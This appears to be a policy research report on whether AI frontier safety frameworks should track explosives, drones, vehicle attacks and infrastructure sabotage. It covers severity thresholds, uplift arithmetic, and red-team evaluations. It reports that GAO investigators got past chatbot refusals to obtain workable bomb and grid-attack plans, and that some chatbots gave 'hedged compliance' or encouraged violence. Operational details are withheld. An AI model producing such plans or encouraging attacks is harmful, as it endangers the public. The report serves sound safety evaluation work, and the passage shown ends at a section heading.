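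Whether a disaster was an accident or sabotage can be disputed. Union Carbide has long maintained that a disgruntled employee sabotaged the Bhopal plant. Indian investigators rejected this claim, and in 2010 a court convicted former managers of negligence.

The destruction of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in June 2023 is closer to an attack. Ukraine blames the Russian forces who controlled the dam, and Russia denies responsibility. Officials on the two sides reported dozens of deaths, but journalists later found evidence of hundreds. Ukraine and the United Nations put damage and losses at nearly $14 billion. If Ukraine is right, an army destroyed a dam it already held, which is weak evidence of what a small group could do from outside.

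### Counting deaths or dollars

A severity threshold based only on deaths would exclude almost all of the sabotage described here. California's law and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also count more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, so an event can qualify without meeting the death threshold.

| Event | Deaths | Cost | More than 50 deaths? | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss? |
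|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunfire at a California substation, 2013 | None | About $15 million | No | No |
| Bombing of the Nord Stream gas pipelines, 2022 | None | At least €1.2 billion to repair, by the operator's estimate | No | Yes |
| North American blackout, 2003 (accident) | About 90 in New York City | $4–10 billion in the United States | Only if excess deaths count | Doubtful, since much of the cost was lost business |
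| Texas freeze, 2021 (storm) | 246 to about 700 | $80–130 billion | Yes | Yes |

The Nord Stream sabotage is the clearest case of an attack that met the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saboteurs destroyed several pipelines under the Baltic Sea.

Whether a blackout meets a financial threshold depends as much on which losses count as on the amount. Most of the cost of a blackout comes from closed businesses and spoiled goods, and only some of that is property damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts "economic damage" of any kind, which suits blackouts better than counting only property damage, but its threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, which even the Texas freeze probably did not reach.

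Both kinds of threshold also work badly for campaigns of repeated attacks. By Cubukcu's count, the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have attacked more than 90 commercial ships with drones and missiles since October 2023. The route carries about $1 trillion in goods a year. The attacks killed a small number of sailors and forced shipping companies to send vessels around Africa at great expense. Most of these attacks, like those in a series of smaller bombings, would individually fall below both thresholds.

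## The argument that AI adds little to these methods

One argument for leaving conventional attacks out of frontier frameworks is that AI barely helps people carry them out. This is convincing for vehicle attacks, which need almost no expertise, but less so for explosives, because many would-be bombers lack practical skill and a model might partly make up for that. Even a small improvement in skill could lead to many deaths if enough people attempt attacks.

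Developers have said little about this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains why the company stopped tracking persuasion and nuclear risks, but gives no reason for leaving out explosives. Developers' criteria for choosing which risks to track are the best guide to their thinking.

### How developers choose which risks to include

To be one of OpenAI's tracked categories, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Apart from measurability, these five criteria are close to the four features on the Frontier Model Forum's list.

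OpenAI and Meta use "net new" in much the same way. An outcome is net new if existing tools could not produce it at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. A bombing by an isolated novice could therefore qualify.

The answer also depends on what counts as an existing tool. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a baseline year. When the Forum surveyed its members in 2025, Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, while Microsoft compared each model with what was currently available, including models with public weights. A new model that explains explosives no better than a rival's model from last year might still add risk by OpenAI's baseline but would add none by Microsoft's.

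Whether a type of attack passes the test of severity depends on how a developer draws its categories. OpenAI requires only that a category include one plausible scenario that reaches its bar for severe harm. Chemical weapons share a category with biological ones, which OpenAI considers potentially more severe, so they don't have to pass on their own. A category for bombs might fail, since no terrorist bomb has killed 1,000 people, but a category for all physical attacks could pass because it would include September 11.

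AI risk should be easier to measure for explosives than for nuclear weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting. Armies, police forces and mining companies employ many people who could judge a model's answers about explosives.

The grid applies the Forum's four features to each conventional method.

| Feature | Explosives | Weaponized drones | Vehicle attacks | Physical sabotage |
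|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened marginal risk | Possible, because many bombers lack skill | Possible, though supply may matter more than skill | Very little, because most adults can drive | Little for simple arson or gunfire, perhaps more for complex systems |
| Severity and scale | Hundreds of deaths in the worst cases | About 100 deaths in the worst cases, which involved an army-like force or missiles as well | 86 deaths in Nice, or thousands if September 11 counts | Few direct deaths, but sometimes more than $1 billion in losses |
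| Credible path to extreme harm | Yes for hundreds of deaths, doubtful for thousands | Yes for small attacks, speculative for large swarms | Yes for dozens of deaths | Yes for blackouts, weaker for mass deaths |
| Immediate or irreversible harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for the damage, but utilities can often restore service within days |

All four methods do immediate harm, but the Forum included this feature because it worries that a developer would have no time to react, and that concern applies less to these methods. After one bombing, a developer could close accounts and strengthen its safeguards before the next, whereas an epidemic would continue whatever the developer did. That difference mostly disappears if the developer has published the model's weights, because it can't take them back.

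A severity threshold excludes most conventional attacks only if it is set high. Explosives easily meet a threshold of 50 deaths, so the case for leaving them out at that level rests mainly on marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to the existing danger.

### Public instructions and expert advice

Instructions for making bombs were easy to find long before chatbots existed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Congress asked the attorney general to study how much of this material was available and whether criminals used it. The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 relevant publications in a quick search of the Library of Congress and more than 110 texts on a single website. It concluded that anyone interested could easily obtain detailed instructions. A model that only repeats such instructions gives an attacker little beyond convenience.

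The same study also gives reasons to think that information matters. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that the suspects had taken from the internet. The Justice Department expected such material to keep playing "a significant role" in attacks.

These numbers are weak evidence for either side. Thirty-four cases are a tiny fraction of the many thousands of American bombing incidents in those years, though few people had internet access for most of the period. Owning a manual also doesn't prove that a bomber needed it. An FBI survey found that bombing incidents rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the Justice Department had no data on how much of the increase, if any, came from easier access to instructions.

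Congress restricted the teaching of bomb-making even though the material was already available. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes the law, which makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use explosives while intending the lesson to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the student plans to commit one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The law does not apply to most ordinary publishing, partly because the US Constitution protects it.

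A chatbot falls somewhere between a publisher and a teacher. It tailors its answers to one person, as a teacher does, but the company that runs it usually knows no more about that person's plans than a publisher knows about a reader's.

Tailored advice can also be more useful than a manual. A novice who has instructions may lack the judgement to use them, and may not know which to trust when they conflict or why an attempt has failed. The Justice Department describes two children, aged 11 and 14, who were badly burned while following instructions from the internet.

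OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already makes this distinction for biological and chemical weapons. It places a model in the lowest of three tiers if the model gathers public information or gives step-by-step guidance. A model reaches the second tier if talking to it is like talking to an expert and it helps a novice solve problems that public websites and manuals would not. A model can therefore add to the risk from chemical weapons even when instructions are public, and there is no obvious reason why bombs should be different. Testing is needed to find out whether current models give that kind of help with explosives.

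### Can a model teach practical skill?

In *Beyond the Internet*, the political scientist Michael Kenney (2010) argued that websites are a limited substitute for terrorist training camps because they are good at spreading technical knowledge but not practical know-how. He used the Greek term *techne* for technical knowledge, which a writer can set out in steps, and *métis* for practical know-how, which people develop by doing something and which varies from place to place.

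For the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney did five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain and interviewed militants, police officers and intelligence analysts. He compared two groups of bombers in Britain. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were highly educated but lacked bomb-making skill. The London bombers of 2005 had less education, but two of them had trained in Pakistan, and their attack killed 56 people, including the bombers.

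Two cases cannot show how often skill determines the outcome, but they suggest that general intelligence and internet access were not enough, since the doctors presumably had both.

This evidence supports opposite conclusions about AI. A model that provides only text provides only *techne*, so a novice who follows its advice will still lack practice. But if many bombers fail because they lack skill, anything that replaces part of that skill could help more of them succeed. Vehicle attacks require hardly any skill to begin with.

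Kenney was writing about manuals and websites, which cannot respond to a reader's mistakes. A model can answer follow-up questions and adapt its explanation to the person asking. That is closer to having an instructor, but it still lacks the hands-on practice that Kenney considered essential. It is uncertain how much conversation can make up for that lack of practice, and an answer for laboratory work may not hold for bombs.

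Some of the know-how in Kenney's cases had nothing to do with weapons. Two of the September 11 hijackers were experienced fighters whom al-Qaeda first intended to use as pilots, but they struggled to rent an apartment, learn English and complete flight training. Men who had lived in Germany for years took over as pilots. A modern chatbot could easily help with English or a rental form. An explosives threshold would not cover that kind of help, and a developer could hardly forbid it.

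Plotters also need practice, but practising can attract the attention of neighbours and the police. A model might reduce the risk of detection by answering questions that a plotter would otherwise have to settle by experiment. It might also increase that risk, because conversations leave records and developers refer some users to the police. This second effect is much weaker when someone runs the model on their own computer.

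### Why plots fail

The available studies suggest that detection stops more plots than lack of skill does, so better advice may make less difference than it would if lack of skill were the main reason that plots failed.

The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a project that compared 121 jihadist plots in the United States with 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. START, the University of Maryland centre that compiles the Global Terrorism Database, reports that the authorities wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of the American plots. Most of those cases involved surveillance or informants, often from an early stage. The plan itself failed in only 16 cases, and the authorities had also intervened in seven of them.

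The pattern is similar in Europe, where Petter Nesser of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has recorded jihadist plots for about two decades. In the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*, he writes that plots mostly fail because security services step in, although some plotters make amateurish mistakes or change their minds.

Researchers need to count foiled plots as well as launched attacks because completed attacks alone give a distorted picture of what people tried to do, as Nesser (2024) argues in *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)*. Jordan (2012), in *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe*, also counted both. For 85 incidents from 2001 to 2010, he recorded the attackers' methods, whether they had been to training camps and how far each incident got, among other things. A study that broke these details down by weapon could test the skill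 argument more directly than an overall count of foiled plots.

When the police arrest a group before it has built anything, nobody learns whether it had the skill to make a working bomb. A lack of skill can also lead to detection. Kenney argues that plotters without practice make mistakes that observant officers can notice. An inexperienced plotter may also look for someone who knows more and find an informant.

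However, attackers don't always need to be competent to succeed. The attackers in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 killed more than 240 people in total despite making careless mistakes, such as picking up traffic fines and acting suspiciously when police questioned them.

Detection limits what better advice can do, because a plot succeeds only if it escapes detection and then works. The table illustrates this with a calculation that starts from the 18 percent of American plots that the authorities did not foil. The other inputs are invented.

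| Scenario | Plots that escape detection | Share of those that work | Plots that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from a model | 18% | 50% | 9% |
| The model gives better advice | 18% | 60% | 10.8% |
| The plotter also avoids people who might inform | 23% | 60% | 13.8% |
| The developer instead reports some plotters to the police | 13% | 60% | 7.8% |

In the last row, the model gives useful advice, but fewer plots succeed than without the model. An uplift test that measures only the quality of a plan would miss this effect. It would also miss the opposite effect, in which more plots succeed because a chatbot replaces an accomplice who might have gone to the police.

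### Materials, vehicles and harm that stays local

An attacker with good advice still has to obtain materials and equipment. Meta treats access to materials as the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, and armed groups in the Sahel seem to lack drones more than the skill to fly them. According to the National Institute of Justice, police officers also know many of the legitimate suppliers whose products might interest a bomber, so an attempt to buy materials can expose a plot.

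Getting materials is a much smaller obstacle for explosives than for a nuclear weapon. Attackers have carried out tens of thousands of bombings since 1970. Many belonged to groups with military supplies, so the total exaggerates how easily an isolated person could get materials, but it does show that some people can get them. Developers also cannot assume that a model is useless for acquiring materials. OpenAI's tests for biological threats include acquisition as one of five stages at which a model might help.

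Vehicle attacks best support the argument that AI adds little. Most adults can drive, and many own or can rent a vehicle. A model might help someone plan an attack or encourage a person who was hesitating, but it could add little to their ability to carry one out. A capability test would therefore probably have almost nothing to measure. Barriers, faster police responses and attention to warning signs in conversations seem better suited to this method than a threshold based on a model's knowledge.

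Easier bomb-making could also lead attackers to switch methods. If someone abandons a ramming to build a bomb with a model's help, the attack could be much deadlier. But most bombings kill nobody, so the switch could also save lives. Counting every such bombing as an additional attack would therefore overstate the effect of AI, unless the bombers would otherwise have done nothing.

The last difference is that an engineered disease could spread by itself, while the harm from a bomb cannot. Chemical weapons do not spread by themselves either, so this difference sets only biological weapons apart from bombs. A model can still give bombers the same help in many places at once. A human instructor can train only a limited number of people and may be arrested, but a widely available model has no comparable limit. The limit is instead the number of people who want to attack, which is small compared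 with the number who use AI.

### More efficient, or something new?

Some terrorism scholars argue that generative AI makes terrorists' work faster and cheaper without changing what they can do. On this view, a model is a better way to search information that was already available. Terrorists have usually adopted new communication technology quickly but preferred simple, familiar weapons. For example, governments once feared that terrorists would carry out destructive cyberattacks, while attackers turned to knives and vehicles. Spending money and attention on imagined AI attacks also leaves less for the threats that security services face now.

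This history is a good reason to distrust elaborate scenarios about new weapons. It is less reassuring about conventional attacks, which are the simple methods terrorists tend to choose. Chatbots are cheap and easy to use, so attackers don't need to be unusually inventive to adopt them.

Efficiency can also be dangerous by developers' own standards. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers help with *known* threats, which OpenAI associates with an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups. New kinds of threat come under the higher, Critical threshold. A model that made familiar bombings more frequent would cause a similar harm to the one the High threshold is meant to prevent, although each attack would probably do less damage.

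Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Inside a tracked category, uncertainty can be enough to make a company act. OpenAI announced its concerns about its model Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Explosives have no tracked category and no required test, so companies don't act without evidence that a model helps bombers, even if that evidence is missing because nobody has looked for it.

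### Comparing small gains with rare catastrophes

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how large it is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a company could in principle set limits on risk itself, as aviation regulators do. But AI developers have little historical data and struggle to estimate risk reliably, so most set capability thresholds instead.

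A rough calculation can still show which assumptions matter:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × rise in success rate × deaths per successful attack

Suppose people attempt 200 conventional attacks a year, AI raises their success rate from 20 to 25 percent, and each success kills 10 people. AI then adds 200 × 0.05 × 10 = 100 expected deaths a year. Now suppose one group a year attempts an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and AI raises its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. AI then adds 1 × 0.001 × 100,000, which is also 100 expected deaths a year.

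The inputs are illustrative, and modest changes to them produce very different totals.

| Scenario | Attempts per year | Success rate without and with AI | Deaths per success | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional attacks, starting case | 200 | 20% → 25% | 10 | 100 |
| AI helps less | 200 | 20% → 21% | 10 | 20 |
| Attacks are less deadly | 200 | 20% → 25% | 2 | 20 |
| AI also leads more people to try | 200 → 250 | 20% → 25% | 10 | 225 |
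| Mass-casualty attack, starting case | 1 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 100,000 | 100 |
| AI helps less | 1 | 0.1% → 0.11% | 100,000 | 10 |
| More groups try | 10 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| The attack causes a pandemic | 1 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 10 million | 10,000 |

In the fourth row, AI also increases the number of attempts, from 200 to 250. Deaths rise from 400 to 625, a difference of 225. A test of whether a model improves people's plans would not measure the part of this increase that comes from additional attackers.

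In the starting case, each conventional attempt kills two people on average, close to the average of about 1.8 for past attacks with explosives and firearms. The number of attempts is harder to choose. Databases count attacks that happened and some plots that the police stopped, but they can't count people who gave up early because the task seemed too difficult. A model may make the most difference to those people.

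If the success rate of attacks rose from 20 to 25 percent, a quarter more attacks would succeed. Terrorists have killed about 52 people a year in Western countries since 2007, so a rise of a quarter would add about 13 deaths a year. Worldwide, they killed 5,582 people in 2025, and the same rise would add about 1,400. The worldwide estimate would hold only if a model helped armed groups with years of combat experience as much as it helped novices, which is very unlikely. Even the Western estimate may be too high, since many attackers there use vehicles or knives.

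The mass-casualty inputs are much less certain. No terrorist attack has killed 100,000 people, so analysts can't learn from past attacks how often groups make a serious attempt or how close they come. Estimates of the added deaths could range from near zero, for someone who believes such an attack is practically impossible, to tens of thousands or more, for someone who expects an engineered pandemic to become feasible.

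Equal averages also hide a large difference in how soon officials could detect the added risk. In the conventional case, successful attacks rise from 40 to 50 a year, and officials might notice the change within a few years. In the catastrophic case, the expected interval between successful attacks falls from 1,000 years to 500. Most generations would see no successful attack at either rate, and a government that waited for evidence would get it only after 100,000 people had died. This is a reasonable argument for acting earlier on catastrophic risks even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

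It does not justify counting deaths from conventional attacks as zero, which is what a severity threshold for single incidents does when every attack falls below it.

Of the inputs for conventional attacks, developers are best placed to study the rise in success rate. Uplift tests come close to measuring it, although a better score on a planning exercise won't translate directly into successful attacks. If a model raises scores by five percentage points but the police stop four-fifths of plots regardless, actual success might rise by only one point.

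## Tests of AI models on bombing and infrastructure attacks

Testers have repeatedly got popular chatbots to help plan bombings and attacks on power grids. In spring 2026, US government investigators obtained a workable plan from each of the four platforms they tried. But most public tests measure whether a model will answer, whereas a capability threshold depends on how much better an attacker does with the model's help.

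### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, describes four covert tests.

GAO investigators chose Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and did not tell the developers. GAO labels the platforms A to D and withholds the prompts, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answer.

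| Platform | Method it proposed | Location | Timing | Did GAO find the plan workable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vehicle bomb | Specific | Exact date and time | Yes |
| B | Vehicle bomb | Specific | Exact date and time | Yes |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific | None | Yes |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific | Season of the year | Yes |

Some news accounts describe both grid plans as drone attacks, but one plan involved firearms. The tests therefore covered explosives, drones and physical sabotage, but not vehicle rammings.

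Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce, although GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time.

GAO asked experts which parts of the plans it could safely check, then verified those parts through research, surveillance and interviews. One expert commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology audits, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

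This is good evidence that the plans were not nonsense, but weaker evidence of how much damage they would do. GAO concluded that its investigators "could have caused grave harm" to the country's security and economy, but an attack on a substation can have an effect while doing far less harm than that, as the 2013 shooting in California showed. It's also unclear whether a novice could have carried out any of the plans, because the experts judged the information and nobody had to act on it.

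Both bomb plans included advice on avoiding police attention. GAO judged that at least one platform had provided enough information to help someone escape detection and build a very large bomb. If the advice on avoiding police is sound, it may matter more than the technical content, since police detect and stop most plots. But an investigator of terrorist plots would be better qualified than a bomb technician to judge that advice, because the investigator would know more about what gets people caught.

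### What four successes can show

GAO ran its experiment once on each platform, according to ABC News, and all four attempts succeeded. If each attempt had the same chance of success and that chance was below about 47 percent, four successes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that investigators like GAO's would succeed about half the time or more across these platforms.

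The result for a single platform is much weaker evidence, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 5 to 100 percent. The platforms also faced different tasks, so the results cannot be used to rank them.

They also lack a comparison group. GAO says that the information "wasn't new" but that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". Speed is one kind of uplift, so this is the report's most important claim for anyone setting a threshold. But GAO doesn't describe a second team that attempted the same task with only a search engine, so "weeks or months" seems to be a judgement rather than something GAO measured.

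If OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical weapons also applied to bombs, GAO's results would easily justify the lowest tier, which covers guidance based on public information. They don't show whether the platforms could coach a novice as an expert would, which would meet the second tier.

### How the companies replied

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO in written comments that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection, and had improved their products since the tests. The tests were more than six months old when GAO released the results, so the products may have improved, but only repeating the tests could confirm it.

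Anthropic said it designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can fail, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The company also disputed the comparison between models. The test's design supports that objection, because there was only a single run and the tasks differed. The objection is weaker against the main finding that all four models produced viable terror plans.

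One company gave GAO a breakdown of more than 300 prompts. About a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and the rest redirections toward something less harmful. Walsh thought this was "almost showing off their safeguards", and pointed out that the investigators had still got what they were after. A refusal rate calculated from those prompts would make the safeguards look effective without showing that GAO had obtained a plan.

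### The counter-terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet, tested many more models in much less depth. It drew its prompts from what it calls real terrorist use cases. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports the pilot's results.

The organization first listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 sub-categories. It then graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of which have public weights. Each prompt was a single text question, with no follow-up and no attempt to get past a refusal. The article therefore treats every figure as a lower bound, which seems right for willingness to help, because real users can ask again.

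| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% of responses |
| Responses that began with a refusal or warning and then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Responses that gave usable help beyond a web search | About a third |
| Refusals of requests about explosives | About 80% |
| Compliance with requests about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations | About two-thirds |

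Tech Against Terrorism calls the second row "hedged compliance". An automated safety test that looks for the language of refusal could mistake these responses for refusals, which would raise the measured refusal rate from 57 to 72 percent without any change in what users received.

The sample included two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Leaving them out would not change the average much. If every model answered the same number of prompts, the rate of full refusals would rise only to about 61 percent.

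How the testers worded a request mattered more. When they gave the models the same technical content with different stated purposes, compliance ranged from 17 to 42 percent. A refusal rate therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts. Two developers could report very different rates for equally safe models because one of them tested with blunter questions.

The 80 percent figure for explosives suggests that developers have worked on this topic even though their frameworks omit it, probably through usage policies and content filters. But the figure is an average across 27 models, and an attacker needs only one that will help. The same models were much more likely to help with operational security, which means keeping a plot secret. Their protections were weakest on this subject, which is one of the most important if most plots fail because the police discover them.

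These breakdowns rest on fairly small samples. Nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models is about 90 per model. If the responses were spread evenly, each sub-category would have roughly 95, with three or four from each model. For a sub-category with a refusal rate of 80 percent, sampling error alone would then be about 8 percentage points either way.

### How the web-search baseline worked

Tech Against Terrorism also tried to address the common objection that everything a chatbot says is already online. For each prompt, its testers used software to run equivalent web searches and compile what a competent person could find in a comparable time. Graders then compared the model's answer with that material and judged that it provided uplift only if it went further. For answers about weapons, they also considered accuracy, because incorrect information would not help an attacker.

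By this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on CBRNE weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave accurate, actionable content, including on explosives. These counts may include the two models without safety training. They also don't reflect how often a model gave such answers, so a model that exceeded the baseline in one answer out of fifty would count the same as one that did so every time.

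The baseline is an improvement on counting refusals, and few tests of terrorist misuse have a comparable one. Its main weakness is that it uses software in place of a person. A program that searches quickly and combines sources well may do better than most novices, in which case the benchmark understates how much a novice would gain. If the program missed good sources or the search engine filtered them out, the benchmark overstates the gain.

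Since 43 percent of responses were not full refusals and about a third of all responses showed uplift, roughly three-quarters of the responses that weren't full refusals must have beaten the search. That share is surprisingly high, given that the US Justice Department found abundant public bomb-making instructions in 1997. The benchmark covers much more than bomb-making, and tailored planning advice may well be harder to find than a manual. Still, the uplift figure calls for some caution, because a somewhat better search could change it a lot.

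Even a perfect baseline of this kind compares only two sets of text, so it doesn't measure whether a person would be more likely to succeed with the better one.

### Tests by campaigners and journalists

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025 for its report *Killer Apps*. Testers posed as teenagers in 18 violent attack scenarios, at least one of which involved a bombing. Perplexity helped with every request and Meta AI with 97 percent, according to AI Productivity, a website that reviews AI tools.

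The widely repeated finding that eight of the ten chatbots helped may cover only those that usually helped, not all those that ever did. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases, so those two may also have helped sometimes.

The group also recorded whether each chatbot tried to talk the user out of violence. Claude did so in 76 percent of its responses, compared with 12 percent across all ten chatbots. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine averaged about 5 percent. Character.AI, a companion service, encouraged violence in seven of the test cases.

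Most tests of dangerous capabilities don't measure whether a model encourages or discourages an attack, though this could affect how many people attempt one. The scenarios covered shootings and other violence as well as bombs, so the overall percentages aren't specific to explosives.

News organizations have run smaller tests. DW, the German broadcaster, describes several in which models explained how to bomb a sports arena or cover a terrorist's tracks when testers phrased their questions in certain ways. Such tests can prove that a failure is possible, but they rarely show how common it is, because reporters publish the exchanges that produced harmful answers.

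In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models, and Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old, would help simulated users plan terrorist attacks. The companies had relaxed some safeguards outside the models for the exercise, so the result reflects the models more than the products the public used.

### Refusal tests and uplift trials

A refusal test and an uplift trial can give opposite results for the same model. A very knowledgeable model that refuses almost everything does well on a refusal test, but it could be dangerous if someone stole the weights or got past its safeguards. A weak model may do badly on a refusal test because it answers every question, even though its answers help nobody.

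Companies need refusal tests to find out whether safeguards work, and uplift trials to find out whether the model needs them. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that measuring a model's willingness to help is more useful than measuring its capability, because capability rises with every generation and any system that reasons like a trained chemist will understand explosives. That is a good argument for testing safeguards on every model, but developers still need thresholds to decide how strong those safeguards must be and whether releasing the weights would be acceptable.

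Researchers on biological risk have gone further in running tests with human participants. In a controlled trial, they randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, give everyone internet access, and have experts grade the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't.

OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students, and half of each group had access to GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

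By 2025, tests that scored written plans showed larger differences between people with and without a model. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4, which used small groups, participants who had the model's help writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, and released it with them.

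Laboratory work is harder than writing a plan. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Among those with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Today's models are much more capable than the ones in that trial, so the result may not hold for them.

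GAO found that experts approved the platforms' plans. Graders similarly preferred the plans that people wrote with Claude. Neither result shows that a novice could carry out such plans, which would take the practical know-how that Kenney thought websites could not teach.

| Test | Who or what did the task | Comparison without the model | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Investigators, on four platforms | None | Whether persistent testers could get a workable plan |
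| Tech Against Terrorism | 27 models, nearly 2,500 responses | Automated web search | Willingness, and content beyond a search |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Testers posing as teenagers, on ten chatbots | None | Willingness, encouragement and discouragement |
| OpenAI's biology trial | 100 biologists and students | People with the internet only | Quality of written answers |
| Active Site's biology trial | 153 novices | People with the internet only | Success at practical tasks |

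### What a test for a threshold would need

To set a threshold for explosives, a developer would first have to decide which attacker it is worried about, such as an isolated novice, and what that person would be trying to do. It would then need test participants who resemble that attacker. GAO's investigators are a poor match because they were professionals who had expert advice and did not intend to build anything.

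The tested model should be a version that doesn't refuse requests, as in Meta's tests for the risks in its framework. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a low score reflected good safeguards or poor knowledge. The comparison group should have internet access and perhaps an older model, depending on the company's chosen baseline. Graders should not know which participants had help from the tested model. Before it sees the data, the company also has to decide what result would trigger action.

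A trial also has to be large enough. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the success rate with it.

| Success rate without and with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
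| 20% → 40% | about 80 |
| 20% → 30% | about 290 |
| 20% → 25% | about 1,090 |

For conventional attacks, a trial the size of Active Site's could detect a model that doubled a novice's chance of success from 20 to 40 percent, but it would probably miss a rise from 20 to 25 percent. A rise that small could still cause many deaths when attempts are common, so a finding of "no significant uplift" from a trial of 150 people would not settle whether AI adds to the danger from bombs. Graded scores carry more information than pass or fail, so a trial using them would need fewer participants, but they would be a less direct measure of whether an attack would succeed.

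### Why explosives are hard to test safely

In biology, researchers can often watch novices do something close to the real work by substituting a harmless organism that requires similar techniques. With explosives, the last step has no harmless substitute, because a device that works is dangerous. People can practise some of the task with inert materials, but this can't show whether the result would have worked.

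A second problem is that a successful trial would leave some participants knowing how to build a bomb. Detecting a rise of five percentage points would mean giving more than 1,000 novices a model that does not refuse and asking them to learn to build one. Screening would reduce the risk that a participant later used the training, but it would also remove the people who most resemble attackers.

GAO withheld its prompts, the detailed plans and the names of the platforms, though it gave the companies its findings when they asked. Withholding these details was sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking or repeating the work. A developer that ran an explosives trial would face the same choice about what to publish. If it withheld the details, readers would have to trust its account of the test, even though the result could delay its own product.

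Partial tests avoid most of these dangers. Bomb technicians could question a model about the kinds of mistakes novices make and judge whether its answers would help, without teaching novices anything. A poor score would be good evidence that the model adds little, but a high score would show only that it knows the subject, as the best current models probably do.

Researchers could also add a comparison group to GAO's design. One team would have 12 hours to write a plan using a chatbot, and another would have 12 hours using a search engine. The same bomb squad commander would grade both plans without knowing which tool each team had used. With enough teams, this would test the claim about hours and weeks. It would still measure only planning, not construction, and the organizers would have to keep the plans secret.

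The other attack methods are easier to test. People can fly a harmless drone around an empty field with or without a model's advice, and engineers can judge plans for attacking a fictional power grid. For vehicle rammings, it would be more useful to measure how a model responds to someone who seems to be considering violence. An uplift trial would not measure this, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate has examined it.

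## Attacks and armed groups known to have used AI

People preparing bombings have consulted chatbots several times since January 2025, and former members of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram describe using them routinely in fighting. The chatbots' contribution is much harder to judge, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without them.

### Three explosions

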